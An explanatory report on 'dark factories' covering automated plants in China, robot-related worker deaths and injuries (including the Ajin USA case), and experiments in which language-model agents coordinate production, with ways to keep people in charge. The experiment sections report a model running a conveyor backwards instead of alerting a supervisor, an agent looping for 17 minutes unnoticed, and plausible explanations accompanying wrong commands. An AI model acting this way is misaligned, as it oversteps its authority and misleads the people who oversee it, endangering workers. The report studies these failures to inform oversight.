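The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi has a phone plant in Beijing's Changping district with 11 production lines that it describes as fully automated and a stated capacity of 10 million phones a year. Some press reports in 2026 gave the rate as one phone a second, which would be about 31.5 million a year if the lines never stopped. Either the lines are idle about two-thirds of the time, or one phone a second is a peak rate. Neither figure indicates how many people deliver components, repair rejected phones and maintain the lines.

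*「ダークファクトリー」を訪ねて AIが支える中国の24時間連続スマート製造* (2026), a Japanese-language report from People's Daily Online based on Xinhua (both Chinese state media), describes a hall at Shenyang Machine Tool where hardly anyone was in sight at ten at night. Driverless carts took parts to more than ten large machining centres, and robot arms gripped the parts and fixed them in place. A manager said that one person used to look after one or two machine tools at most, loading them by hand, and that the new line had raised efficiency by 50%.

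The same system sounds an alarm when it detects flames or someone smoking in key areas of the factory, which suggests that people sometimes go in.

At a plant that processes ore for the steelmaker Ansteel, robots inspect and clean the hall around two large mills. Employees supervise and control the whole process from a centre two kilometres away, so anyone who needs to see or touch a machine has to travel to it first.

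People's Daily Online also gives official totals of more than 56,000 basic smart factories, 9,000 advanced ones, 500 rated "excellent" and 15 flagships. These grades are for digital equipment and management, so the totals don't show how many factories run without staff.

### A night shift in a machining cell

Accounts of dark factories say little about what happens when a robot stops overnight. The Shenyang report, for example, omits who receives the call and how long help takes to arrive. *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?* (Singh, 2026), a trade-press review, describes the typical success as a machining cell that makes one part for weeks, with a robot loader, automatic pallet changes, measurement during machining and monitoring of tool wear. The following shift uses invented times to show how such a cell could work.

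Two mills, A and B, share a store of 32 pallets. Before going home at ten, the evening operator clamps a gear housing onto each pallet. A housing takes 30 minutes to machine, so the two mills should finish all 32 by six in the morning.

| Time | Event | Signal or person involved |
|---|---|---|
| Every 30 minutes | The loader takes out a finished housing and puts in the next | The mill signals that its spindle has stopped and its door is open |
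| A few seconds later | The mill starts cutting | The loader signals that its arm is clear and the pallet is locked |
| 1:30 | Mill A stops after its seventh housing | A measuring probe finds a hole outside its limits |
| 1:31 | The cell controller gives the most urgent remaining housings to mill B | The controller also sends a message to the technician on call |
| 2:15 | The technician arrives | The drive took 45 minutes |
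| 2:45 | Mill A starts again | The technician has replaced a chipped cutter and checked the settings |

The cell completes 29 housings that night, or 28 good ones if the one with the bad hole is scrap. Without the technician, mill A would have stood still until six and the total would have been 23. Moving work to mill B only ensures that the urgent housings get done. It doesn't recover the lost output, because B already had enough work for the whole night.

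The technician's trip therefore saved six housings. A mill, unlike a furnace, stops safely, so a company might reasonably decide that six housings aren't worth waking someone for and leave the mill stopped until morning.

### Why few plants run wholly unattended

In the example, people did much of the night's work beforehand by clamping 32 housings onto pallets. When the pallets run out, the mills stop, however reliable they are. The company could buy a larger pallet store or a robot that clamps castings, but the robot would have to handle castings that vary in shape and lie at odd angles.

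Cutters wear out too. If a cutter lasts 100 minutes and each housing needs 8 minutes of its cutting time, it can machine 12 housings, but each mill has 16 to do. Each mill needs a second cutter of the same kind and a way to tell when to switch. Chips and coolant also build up, and long curls of metal can wrap around a tool or block a clamp. Singh lists chip and coolant handling, duplicate sensors and automatic inspection among the costs a company must recover. Companies with steady demand for the same part can usually recover these costs, but small workshops with short runs rarely do.

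Even faults that rarely affect any one part can stop a cell often over many nights of production. If each housing has a 1% chance of causing a stop that needs a person, the chance that all 32 go through is 0.99^32, or about 72%, so the cell stops on more than one night in four. If a plant has ten such cells and faults occur independently, all ten run through the night without a stop only about once in 25 nights. A plant of that size might as well keep one technician on the night shift, which probably explains why so many "dark" factories have a few people in them.

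A new part may need different clamps, cutters and programs, and somebody usually checks the first piece before the machine makes the rest of the batch. Singh concludes that variety is the practical limit on unattended work, because unplanned differences require judgement, which automated cells are poor at. Bidding and rerouting can send a job to another machine only if that machine already has the right clamp.

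Companies hope to avoid some of the stops by predicting them. A digital twin is a software model of a machine, updated with live data from it, that can forecast when a part will wear out. Singh cites interviews with maintenance staff in which most of the projects described were pilots or covered only one task. Many were "digital shadows", which collect and display data but cannot act on the machine. Forecasts displayed overnight are useful only if someone is on duty to read them, either on site or at a remote-control centre.

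### How common it is, and the 64% projection

Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of factories that run without staff, and companies count them differently. ASE, a Taiwanese company that packages and tests computer chips, reports 56 "lights-out" factories, but a machine shop that leaves one cell running overnight may use the same term. Chip plants are well suited to running without staff because their products are small and uniform and people bring in dust.

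The World Economic Forum has described full automation in different ways. Its *Views from the Manufacturing Front Line* (2023), written with the University of Cambridge, said that fully automated operations were "rarely feasible or the most efficient". Its *Human Machine Collaboration in Industrial Operations* (June 2026) said that fully autonomous production lines already operated in car, electronics and semiconductor plants. Both can be true, because a plant may have one autonomous line among many others, with people working around it.

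The World Economic Forum's *Explore the future of industrial work* breaks industrial work into tasks and classifies each as human-led, human-with-machine or machine-led. In its "future state", machines lead 64% of production tasks and 44% of supply chain tasks. In maintenance, the largest group is human-with-machine, at 67%.

The figures describe a scenario, not a measurement. The Forum's summary of the results gives no year for the future state and cites no survey of factories. The World Economic Forum's *New Human-Machine Collaboration Framework to Prepare Industrial Workforce for Intelligent Factories* (2026) presents the figures as part of a framework that helps companies redesign workflows and train staff. A picture of where work might be heading is useful for that purpose, but it is a weak forecast because another group could sort the same tasks differently.

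A share of tasks also differs from a share of working hours or jobs. Moving a pallet and finding out why a hole is too large each count as one task, but the second may take a technician half the night. If machines took over 64 of 100 tasks, the other 36 could still require someone in the building on every shift. The maintenance figure suggests this, since the Forum expects people to remain involved in most maintenance work, which is also where robots have most often killed people.

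### Robot-related deaths in the United States, 1992 to 2017

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each case to confirm that a robot was involved. Layne found 41 deaths in 26 years. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the person. Of the 41 deaths, 34 involved stationary robots and seven involved mobile ones.

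At least 24 of the 41 people died while someone was doing maintenance on the robot. Seventeen of those cases include a description of the work, and in 12 it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. These small interventions keep an automated line going, and an operator may do several in a shift without thinking of them as maintenance.

Maintenance appears in the records of 42% of the deaths up to 2004 and 73% of those after. Some of the increase probably comes from fuller descriptions. From 2011 onwards, the census gave its staff much more space to describe each death, and the share of records that named the type of robot also rose, from 53% to 91%. The increase therefore does not establish that automation has moved the danger from ordinary work to repairs. With so few deaths, and no figure for the hours people spent near robots, the study cannot show how the risk to each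 worker changed.

### Why a waiting robot looks idle

People usually enter a robot's enclosure because the robot has stopped. But a robot can stand still for several reasons, and in most of these cases its motors are still ready to move. The table is from a Hyundai robot manual that ManualsOnline reposted.

| Why the robot is standing still | Power to the motors | May a person enter? |
|---|---|---|
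| Pause, for example after a minor fault | On | No, except to clear certain minor faults with special precautions |
| Emergency stop or open safety gate | Off | Yes, with care |
| Waiting for a signal from another machine | On | No |
| Finished its program | On | No |
| Standby | On | No |

The arm is motionless in all five states, so a person at the gate can't tell them apart by looking. A robot that is waiting for another machine has paused at a conditional step in its program; it has not failed, and will continue as soon as the condition is met.

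The press, robot and conveyor described earlier could injure someone this way. Suppose dust on the conveyor's sensor makes an empty place look full, so the robot stops with the part in its gripper. A worker steps in and wipes the sensor, which closes the last open contact on the rung. The PLC permits the movement within a hundredth of a second, and the arm swings down to where the worker is standing.

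A robot that is still in automatic mode may be waiting for a signal, and workers have been hit when the signal arrived. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a technical manual from the US workplace safety agency, describes a service worker who cleaned the reflector of a light sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor signaled the robot to resume, and it struck the worker. The arrival of parts can have the same effect. OSHA's *Guidelines for Robotics Safety* (1987) describes a welder operator who made an adjustment without stopping the robot and was hit on the head when the next batch of parts arrived.

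When machines allocate work among themselves, a start signal can reach a machine in more ways. If a mill breaks down elsewhere in the hall, a controller may send its parts to a machine that a technician is standing in, and the arrival of the cart carrying them may meet the last condition for that machine to start. Removing the machine from the bidding for work keeps it from being assigned new jobs, but its motors still have power and an earlier job may still be waiting. To be safe, the technician has to cut off the power and make sure that nobody else can restore it, as the rules on isolating machines require.

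### The death of Regina Elsea at Ajin USA

On 18 June 2016, a robot struck Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old machine operator, at the Ajin USA car-parts plant in Cusseta, Alabama, and she died the next day. A temporary agency had placed her there, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Alabama auto parts supplier to Kia and Hyundai, staffing agencies face $2.5M* (2016). Most of what follows comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission's *Decision and Order*, in which a judge examined security video, witness statements and the company's own emails.

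The line welded dashboard frames in a row of fenced robot cells. Welding dust settled on the sensors that detected parts, and operators regularly entered the cells to wipe them. Light curtains, which stop a machine when someone breaks a beam, protected people who reached in from the front. Elsea was trying to clear a sensor deeper inside, where no light curtain protected her.

Ajin's written procedure for entering the robot cell required an operator to put the robots on hold, switch to manual mode, open the gate and hang a personal lock on it. Opening the gate shut off the robots, and the lock kept anyone from closing it. Everyone who entered had to add their own lock, so that the robots could not start until the last person had come out.

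In about 70 minutes of video, nobody places a lock. Shortly after the one-hour mark, machinery in a cell stopped, and several employees, including two supervisors, went in through the front gate. Elsea followed a little over a minute later. She was about half a metre from her supervisor when the robot started and crushed her against other equipment. One of the supervisors later agreed that a single lock on the open gate would have prevented the accident.

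The judge describes the accident without attributing the restart to a particular signal. The OSHA case makes a cleared sensor a plausible cause, but the people in the cell may have triggered the restart in some other way.

Skipping the lock saved operators time. One testified that changing a welding tip took three or four minutes with the full procedure and one or two without it. Another said that she changed tips four or five times a day, so skipping the procedure would have saved her perhaps ten minutes a shift. Bloomberg's *Inside Alabama's auto jobs boom* (2017) reported that faults were frequent, that maintenance staff were slow to arrive, and that Elsea's team rarely reached its production quota. The video shows that her supervisors were already inside. It is better evidence on this point than Bloomberg's account, in which Elsea picked up a tool and went in to clear the fault herself.

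Ajin's managers had received written warnings in 2014, 2015 and May 2016 that employees were not locking out machines and that supervisors allowed it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case* reports that in the last 15 minutes before the accident, workers entered cells without following the procedure at least five times in front of their supervisors. Ajin pleaded guilty to a wilful violation and had to pay a $500,000 fine, the legal maximum, and $1 million to Elsea's estate. In 2023 an administrative law judge upheld most of OSHA's separate citations, with penalties of more than $1.3 million, according to the agency's *Administrative law judge affirms citations* (2023). The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission's *ALJ Decision in Joon, LLC d/b/a Ajin USA* records that the commission then took up the decision for review,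 so the disputed part of that sum may have changed.

Operators at Ajin had a working way to stop the robots and were required by procedure to use it, but their supervisors taught them by example not to. Better coordination among the machines would not have helped, although better sensors might have, because each false "part present" signal gave someone another reason to enter the robots' work area.

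### Newer injury data

Deaths are rare, so injuries give a broader picture. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) found 1,076 claims for robot-related injuries in the records of Ohio's state insurer (*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*). About 85% were for medical treatment only or for a week or less off work. Yearly claims fell by 51% over the 20 years, and those in manufacturing fell from 68 in 2001 to 23 in 2020.

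Factories installed many more robots in this period, so the risk per robot has probably fallen even further. Suresh and colleagues suggest that safety standards and better technology contributed. The data aren't enough to confirm this, since they include neither the number of robots nor the hours people spent near them. The insurer covers only about two-thirds of Ohio's workers, and many plants closed for part of 2020 during the pandemic.

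Part of the apparent improvement might also come from factories hiring more people through agencies, because the insurer counts agency workers under services. Agency workers in manufacturing settings made 98 claims. But claims in the whole service sector rose only from 6 to 8 a year, so adding them to the manufacturing figures still leaves a fall from 74 to 31. The decline looks real, but Suresh and colleagues warn that temporary workers often get too little safety training and do not know the workplace well.

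Sanders and colleagues identified 77 robot-related incidents in severe injury reports that US employers filed between 2015 and 2022. Their study, *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, calls for guards that can detect a single hand or finger and measures that limit finger amputations after contact.

None of these datasets separates night shifts with a full crew from nights when one technician comes in alone. In 1979, in the first known robot-related death in the United States, a robot arm struck a worker who was retrieving parts at a car plant. Layne notes that the robot kept working and that nobody found the worker for another 30 minutes. If the technician who drives out to mill A at two in the morning is injured, they could lie there until six unless the company has someone check by phone or camera.

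## Language models coordinating machines, 2023 to 2026

A machining cell that runs overnight stops when something happens that no engineer planned for, and somebody has to work out what went wrong. Since 2023, researchers have been testing whether large language models can take over part of this work. A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Given an order in ordinary words and a list of what each machine is doing, it can write out what should happen next, even in situations nobody described to it beforehand, but what it writes can be wrong and still read just as well as a correct answer.

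### How a language-model agent runs a machine

A language model only produces text, so an ordinary program sends it text and turns its answers into commands for the machines. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich.

Suppose a plate carrying five wooden blocks has just arrived at an inspection module. The program writes a prompt (the text that the model will continue) containing the agent's instructions, the current state of the factory and a list of the skills the agent may use at that moment. The model answers with the name of one skill, such as "load plate", and any values it needs. The program passes the answer to a tool server, which calls the matching OPC UA method, and the module's controller moves the plate. The controller then reports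 success or an error. The program adds this report and the new state to the prompt, and the model picks the next skill, "inspect". This repeats until the model writes an ordinary sentence instead of choosing a skill.

The tool server follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for describing functions to language models. Only the server stores the module's network address and exact command format, so engineers who replace a module need to update its server but not the agent's program.

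In one of the simplest tests, this system took 70 seconds to perform 18 actions, or about four seconds each. That is far too slow for an interlock, so the model makes the kind of decision a foreman or an MES would make. A person could read every action at that speed, at least on one line and for a short time.

Agents can also write a fixed program before production starts, which gives an engineer time to check it. In November 2026, Siemens announced an agent that explains, checks and creates control logic for process plants. An agent that chooses actions while the machines are running gives people much less time to check its decisions, but only this kind of agent can respond to a fault that nobody foresaw.

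### Plans and exceptions in the Stuttgart laboratory

In *Towards autonomous system*, Xia, Shenoy and colleagues (2023) connected a language model to a small modular production facility at the University of Stuttgart. The facility had modules for storage, inspection, machining, painting and laser printing, and a mobile robot carried workpieces between them. A "manager" agent received a task in ordinary words and a list of each module's skills, and wrote a sequence of skills. "Operator" agents then broke each skill into smaller functions. To transport a workpiece, for example, the robot had to dock at a module, load the piece, undock, drive to the next module and unload.

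In one task, a customer had returned a wooden nameplate and wanted a logo painted on the back. Without a preprogrammed sequence, the manager agent planned to fetch the plate from storage, take it to the painting module, print the logo, take it to inspection, test it and return it to storage.

Xia and colleagues evaluated 50 plans from text-davinci-003, a long-outdated OpenAI model. Of these, 48 (96%) could run without an error, 44 (88%) would make the right product and only 3 (6%) had no unnecessary steps. At least four plans would therefore have made the wrong product without any error message to alert an operator.

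Xia's doctoral dissertation, *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), describes the test as 50 distinct tasks and reports that 88% of the plans ran successfully on the equipment. The 2023 paper instead describes 50 outputs for one example of the manager agent. If the 2023 description is right, the 88% measures how consistently the model handled one kind of request and gives very little evidence of how it would handle others.

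The 2023 agents wrote a plan but received no feedback on what happened when the machines carried it out. In *Control Industrial Automation System with Large Language Model Agents*, Xia, Jazdi and colleagues (2024) gave the agents a running list of events, such as a sensor detecting a workpiece. The dissertation reports a test of 100 situations in which the model had to give the correct next command. Judging from the totals, about 68 were routine and 32 were exceptions, such as a missing part or a failed sensor. Each model was tested before and after extra training on pairs of events and correct commands.

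| Model | Routine cases correct, before → after training | Exceptions correct, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% → 100% | 41% → 100% |
| Llama-3-70B | 87% → 94% | 50% → 97% |
| Llama-3-8B | 53% → 99% | 3% → 91% |
| Qwen2-7B | 63% → 97% | 69% → 97% |
| Mistral-7Bx8 | 34% → 61% | 19% → 9% |

Before training, GPT-4o got every routine case right and most exceptions wrong. A supervisor who had seen it handle only routine cases would have had no reason to expect those errors. Training removed the weakness in four of the five models, but the fifth, Mistral, became better at routine work and worse at exceptions.

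Training may also help less in a working plant. Xia writes that training changes a model's behaviour across all inputs and makes sense only if engineers can describe the range of inputs to expect. That range is difficult to describe for exceptions, because engineers use language models to handle them precisely when nobody can list them all.

In one exception, a conveyor failed to move forward and the correct command was to alert the supervisor. The model instead ran the conveyor backwards, with the explanation that this might clear a jam. A technician might try the same thing, but would probably first check whether anyone's hand was in the conveyor. Under Toyota's jidoka, the conveyor would have stayed stopped until a person came.

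The models' explanations were a poor guide to whether their commands were correct. Human raters scored the explanations on a five-point scale. GPT-4o's explanations for the exceptions averaged 4.0 before training, although 59% of its commands in those cases were wrong. A supervisor who checked only whether the explanation made sense would have let many of the wrong commands through. People watched the laboratory experiments throughout and could step in.

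### Six modules and three ways to arrange the agents

The experiment by Köhle and colleagues, published in October 2026, is a more demanding test because some of the machines gave false reports. It used a simulation of a real demonstration line, in which a hexagonal conveyor connects six modules: a plate dispenser, two assembly modules, an inspection station, a recycling module that removes blocks from faulty plates, and a delivery station. Each order specifies up to five wooden blocks on a plate, including the type of each block and sometimes its rotation.

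The researchers arranged the agents in three ways. In the orchestrator version, a central agent controlled the conveyor and sent tasks to six specialist agents, one for each module. In the peer-to-peer version, the six specialists worked without a central agent, and each could move plates along the conveyor at its own edge and message certain other agents. In the third version, a single agent had the tools for every module. This version works like an MES with a language model inside it, so the machines do not really decide anything jointly. The specialists in the other two versions exchanged written messages over MQTT.

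All three versions attempted nine challenges, ten times each. The first six were ordinary production, with complications such as an empty magazine, one defective block or two orders at once. The last three contained faults that no machine reported. The table also gives the minimum number of skill calls needed to fulfil each order.

| Challenge | Fewest calls | Orchestrator | Peer-to-peer | Single agent |
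|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5: single orders | 18–41 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6: two orders at once | 36 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 7: one assembly module holds only defective blocks | 18 | 20% | 90% | 100% |
| 8: an assembly module reports insertions but places no blocks | 18 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 9: a conveyor segment reports moves but the plate stays put | 21 | 100% | 50% | 40% |
| Mean of all nine | | 87% | 93% | 93% |

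The single agent was also the fastest, averaging 163 seconds per challenge. The orchestrator averaged 279 seconds and the peers 353, partly because they had to exchange messages and compete for the same graphics processor.

The only human role in the nine challenges was that of an operator who had to confirm that an empty magazine had been refilled. Nobody supervised the agents' choices as part of the test, so the solve rates don't show whether a person could have noticed a bad choice or improved the result.

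### Finding a fault that no machine reports

Challenges 8 and 9 contain silent faults in the strict sense, because a machine reports success although nothing physical has happened. In challenge 7, the assembly module does insert the blocks, but they are all bad, and the inspection station rejects the plate without giving the cause.

A plate may be rejected because of a single defective block, in which case the agent should empty the plate and try again, as in challenge 5, or because the whole supply is bad, in which case trying again achieves nothing. The agent has to decide how many rejections make a bad supply the more likely explanation. In one run, the single agent's written reasoning included the line "Wait, maybe I should try the other assembly module". It switched modules in all ten runs, although its instructions contained no procedure for this fault.

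The orchestrator usually failed to take this step and instead kept sending the plate from assembly to inspection to recycling and back to assembly. Köhle and colleagues report that the failed runs lasted about 17.5 minutes on average before timing out. Even the two successful runs took 258 and 292 calls. An extra round of recycling and assembly takes about 20 calls, so the orchestrator probably repeated the loop roughly a dozen times in each before it tried the other module.

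The orchestrator's prompt contained rules for where to send a plate after inspection, and the model may have followed them too closely, though the experiment did not test this explanation. Splitting assembly and inspection between two agents may also have contributed, because neither had the whole history of failures.

To a supervisor, this loop would look like a busy line, because plates move, arms insert blocks, and every command succeeds. The clearest sign of the loop is a run of rejected plates, which a simple counter could show after the third or fourth. The loop also needs a limit set outside the model. *From Detection to Action* (2026), for example, describes agents for process plants that must hand control to the safety system if they find no safe plan in time.

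The ranking reversed when a conveyor segment failed. The central orchestrator, which had been worst at handling a fault in one module's supplies, was best at handling this one. It controlled the conveyor and had few other tasks, so it soon sent the plate round the hexagon the other way. The single agent had to handle routing, assembly, inspection and delivery in one long prompt, and often kept retrying the same move. Among the peers, an agent that suspected a belt fault had to convince the others, and half the runs failed.

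### The state report and the filter

An agent can detect the dead segment only if it notices that the plate has not moved. A program called the state tracker recorded plates, belts and inspection results and added this record to every prompt. When the researchers removed the record for the single agent, its solve rate fell from 40% to 20% on the conveyor fault and from 100% to 90% on each of the other two faults. Without the record, the agent could not tell a real fault from its own mistake about where things were.

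The tracker received changes from the simulation, which always has the true position of every plate. A real plant might not have this information, and someone would have to install sensors that detect the plate independently of the conveyor's controller. If the tracker relied on the conveyor's own "move completed" message, the record would put the plate in the wrong place and the agent would see no discrepancy.

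Before each call to the model, a second program filtered the agent's list of skills, removing any that were physically impossible at that moment. If no plate was inside the inspection module, for example, it removed "inspect". The filter resembles an interlock, except that it keeps the model from choosing a command instead of blocking the command at the machine.

The filter prevents some mistakes, but the researchers did not run the challenges without it, so it is unclear how much of the success was due to the filter and how much to the model. It does not stop actions that are possible but pointless, such as those in the 17-minute loop, which were all physically valid. The filter is also not a safety function, because it calculates what is possible from the same record that the agents use, and this record contains plates and blocks but no people.

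### What ten successes in ten runs show

A 100% solve rate over ten runs is limited evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent with failure rate p succeeds ten times in a row with probability (1 − p)^10, which is about 5% for p = 26%. Ten successes therefore rule out failure rates above about 26% at 95% confidence, but an agent that fails on one order in five could still produce the same result.

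To show that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, the researchers would need about 300 runs without a failure. Each version succeeded in all 50 runs of challenges 1 to 5, and combining these runs lowers the upper limit on the failure rate to about 6% if the five challenges are equally difficult. A line that fills 500 orders a day could still have up to 30 failures a day. By the same calculation, the 32 exceptions handled without a mistake in the Stuttgart test leave room for a failure rate of about 9%. These limits hold only for conditions like those in the tests. All ten runs of a challenge used the same order and fault, and a different layout could give a different rate.

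The large differences in the table are unlikely to be due to chance. If the orchestrator and the single agent were equally good at challenge 7, a result as lopsided as 2 successes against 10 would occur less than once in a thousand experiments. The overall ranking is much less certain. The gap between 87% and 93% is six runs out of 90, and it depends on which faults the researchers included. If they had included a second conveyor fault and got the same results as on the first, the averages would have been 88%, 89% and 88%.

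Solve rates also don't measure efficiency. The single agent took between 23 and 77 calls to solve challenge 7, and each run counted equally. *Factory-simulator* (Wodecki, Godlewski and Chojna, 2026) offers a way to measure efficiency in money. In one example, two conventional planning programs both delivered all 40 monitors on time, but one earned slightly less because it bought and stored more material. The software can also return to an earlier point in a completed run and try another decision with the same disturbances, which would help a supervisor tell a bad decision from an unlucky one. So far, Wodecki and colleagues have tried the software with a team of language-model agents in only four illustrative runs.

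### Stronger models and physical machines

Köhle and colleagues used Gemma4 31B, an open model with about 31 billion parameters, compressed to fit on one graphics card. They ran it locally so that network delays would not distort the timings. A factory might choose such a model for privacy or because its internet connection is unreliable. But Gemma4 31B is much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, so its failures are a poor guide to how those models would perform. A stronger model would probably break out of the retry loop sooner, though nobody has repeated the nine challenges with one to check.

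Tests with other models and real equipment partly fill the gap. In *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface*, Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues (2025) connected five models to a real Siemens controller and gave each 50 commands, such as raising a motor's speed by 30. OpenAI's GPT-5 and its two smaller versions carried out 96% to 98% correctly, and the two open models each carried out 90% correctly. The largest GPT-5 did no better than the smaller versions, but each made only one or two errors, too few to rank them.

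Most of the errors came from a missing minus sign. When told to reduce the speed by 10, GPT-5 raised it by 10, and the controller carried out the command. The command was valid and the machine's report was accurate, so only someone who compared the new speed with the original request would have caught the mistake. Hofmann and colleagues had given the models one tool for both raising and lowering values, and separate tools would probably have prevented many of these errors. The researchers also counted it as a failure when GPT-5 mini asked for confirmation of an ambiguous command. That is reasonable in a test of accuracy, but in a factory, asking could be the most useful response.

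The researchers then moved the system to a spray-coating machine with a robot arm. An operator could say "Start the process, but with 20% higher speed", and a small local model changed the setting and started the job. A person initiated every action. The test shows that language models can operate real machines through OPC UA, but the model did not have to diagnose faults or coordinate other machines.

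Siemens is trying agents on a larger scale at its electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany. In a press release of 20 October 2026, the company said that agent-based production planning there could cut costs by up to 20%. This figure is the company's best case and does not measure how often planners had to correct the agents. EconoTimes' *Siemens Executive Sees AI Raising Factory Automation to 80%* (2026) describes the tools as being in testing. In the same article, Siemens board member Cedrik Neike put factory automation at 30% to 40% today and thought it could reach 70% to 80%. According to Леви (2026), in *Окончательное решение остается за человеком* ("The final decision remains with a human"), a fully autonomous factory is still a goal.

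These tests cover strong models on simple commands, weaker models on hard faults in a simulation, and company trials with few published details. No published experiment appears to have tested one of the strongest models running a physical line where it must find faults that the machines do not report.

### More assistants and fewer negotiators

The experiments in Stuttgart and Munich are unusual because their agents control production. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews 88 publications, selected from 2,341, on industrial agents built around language models and similar systems. Only 19 concerned production and manufacturing control. The rest dealt with engineering design, power grids, logistics and other fields.

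Three-quarters of the systems in the review were in laboratory validation or demonstration. Only eight, or 9.1%, came with evidence of deployment. The true share could be higher, because companies have little reason to publish what they use and often want to keep it secret. The search also ended on 8 September 2025, so the review misses more than a year of rapid development. But it excluded purely conceptual work, which would have lowered the share.

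Henkel and colleagues compared their results with an earlier review of industrial software agents, most of which predated language models.

| What the publications showed | Older agents | Language-model agents | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction with people | 28.8% | 65.9% | +37.1 |
| Dealing with uncertainty | 6.7% | 42.0% | +35.3 |
| Negotiation between agents | 42.4% | 3.4% | −39.0 |

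The systems' purposes also changed. Helping users did not appear as a purpose in the older review, but 71 of the 88 newer publications listed it. Planning fell from 35.6% of all stated purposes to 6.5%, partly because the newer systems each have more purposes, so any one purpose makes up a smaller share of the total.

One of the assistants, MICA (Wen, Peng and colleagues, 2025), is designed for assembly workers. A camera records what the worker sees, and five language agents answer spoken questions about assembly, parts, maintenance and faults. A separate checker compares the answers with safety rules and the manuals. The worker does the assembly and can correct the system aloud if it misidentifies the current step.

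The older agents negotiated with each other and interacted relatively little with people, while most of the newer ones communicate with a person. This suggests that, at least in research, language models have so far been used mainly to support workers rather than simply to remove them from production.

But interacting with an agent is different from having authority over it, since a planner who chats with one all day may have no practical way to stop it. The two reviews also used different selection criteria, and many of the newer systems contain only a few agents, so there is less to negotiate. The figures describe what researchers chose to build and publish. They don't measure effects on jobs, though a good assistant could let one planner do work that used to need three.

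*A Large Language Model-based multi-agent manufacturing system for intelligent shopfloor* (2024) describes agents that still negotiate much as in the contract net, inviting bids, submitting them and choosing the winner, but with a language model supplying the reasoning. Henkel and colleagues suggest leaving scheduling and route planning to conventional methods, which are better at well-defined calculations, and using language models to interpret unclear information. For the gear housing, the mills could keep bidding by fixed rules while a language model explains the result to the foreman or investigates a mill that never wins a bid.

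### Thin and thick autonomy

Zhang (2026), in *Agent Manufacturing*, argues that language-model agents differ in kind from bidding agents, and describes the difference as one between thick and thin autonomy. An agent with thin autonomy makes choices within a fixed protocol. A machine in Production 2000+, for example, could win or lose a workpiece, but it could not invent a new kind of message or change the auction rules. An agent with thick autonomy can partly create or change the protocol while the system is running. It might raise a problem for which the designers provided no message, suggest a way around a tool that has failed in a new way, or reopen a goal that no longer makes sense.

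Designers kept the older systems safe largely by limiting what agents could say and do, so an engineer could analyse the possibilities in advance. Zhang's main conclusion is that this solution does not transfer to the new agents, because nobody can list everything they might do. Existing safety standards assume control logic that engineers can analyse completely, and Zhang considers certifying the new agents an unsolved problem.

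One objection is that this is a new name for old research. Holonic manufacturing already had agents that planned and adapted, and researchers have begun to put language models in holonic designs. Zhang accepts that AI research already had this kind of ability. The reply is that language models have made it cheap and general enough for industry to start using, which changes the practical problem.

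The reply is fair, but the distinction is less sharp in practice. The agents in the Munich experiment could write anything to each other and choose any order of actions, which resembles thick autonomy. But they had a fixed list of skills and fixed message channels, a filter checked every choice, and none of them changed the protocol. The Stuttgart agents, too, could only combine skills that engineers had provided. Zhang also expects most early systems to be partial cases. In the essay's example, agents coordinate a factory's work while people set the goals and approve risky actions. Zhang notes that no deployed system yet fully has any of the abilities involved.

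The older safety argument still holds for some protections when a language model coordinates the machines. The guards and interlocks that keep a robot from hitting someone never relied on the bidding rules, so they work equally well with a language model, provided that it cannot change or bypass them. An engineer can also still check each skill separately, because the list of skills is finite. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) adds an external program that checks every proposed recovery before it reaches the plant.

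When a language model coordinates the machines, the guarantees about the whole sequence disappear. Bussmann and Schild could prove that the rules of Production 2000+ never led to deadlock, because every agent had to follow them. No such proof covers a language model that decides when to try again, and it would have excluded the kind of behaviour seen in the orchestrator's 17-minute loop. Engineers can recover part of the guarantee by putting a fixed rule outside the model, such as one that takes an assembly module off the list of available skills after three rejected plates. This rule ends the loop whatever the model writes, but engineers can only add it if they anticipate the loop.

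## Keeping people in charge of agent-run production, 2024 to 2026

Engineers can keep a language-model agent in check in several ways, each of which catches different mistakes. They can set a fixed rule outside the model, make the agent ask before it acts, install a separate safety controller, have the machine pause for a remote operator, let the agent write a program for approval before production starts, or record its decisions for later review.

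### Approval before risky actions

An approval step holds a proposed action until a person accepts or rejects it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common order of checks. Deny rules first block some actions unconditionally. Allow rules then let low-risk actions through, and the rest go to a person. Designers sort actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them.

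On a machining line, a deny rule might block any change to a robot's speed limit, while an allow rule lets the agent send a cart to an idle mill. A request to scrap forty housings would go to the foreman. Whether an action can be undone is a less useful test here than in an office, because cuts and drilled holes are permanent. If every irreversible action needed approval, the foreman would have to approve every cut, so factory rules have to depend mainly on how much damage an action could do.

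Human approval works best for catching a single decision that is plainly wrong, but it is weak protection against a series of decisions that each look reasonable. A foreman who approved each step of the orchestrator's 17-minute loop would have seen only sensible requests.

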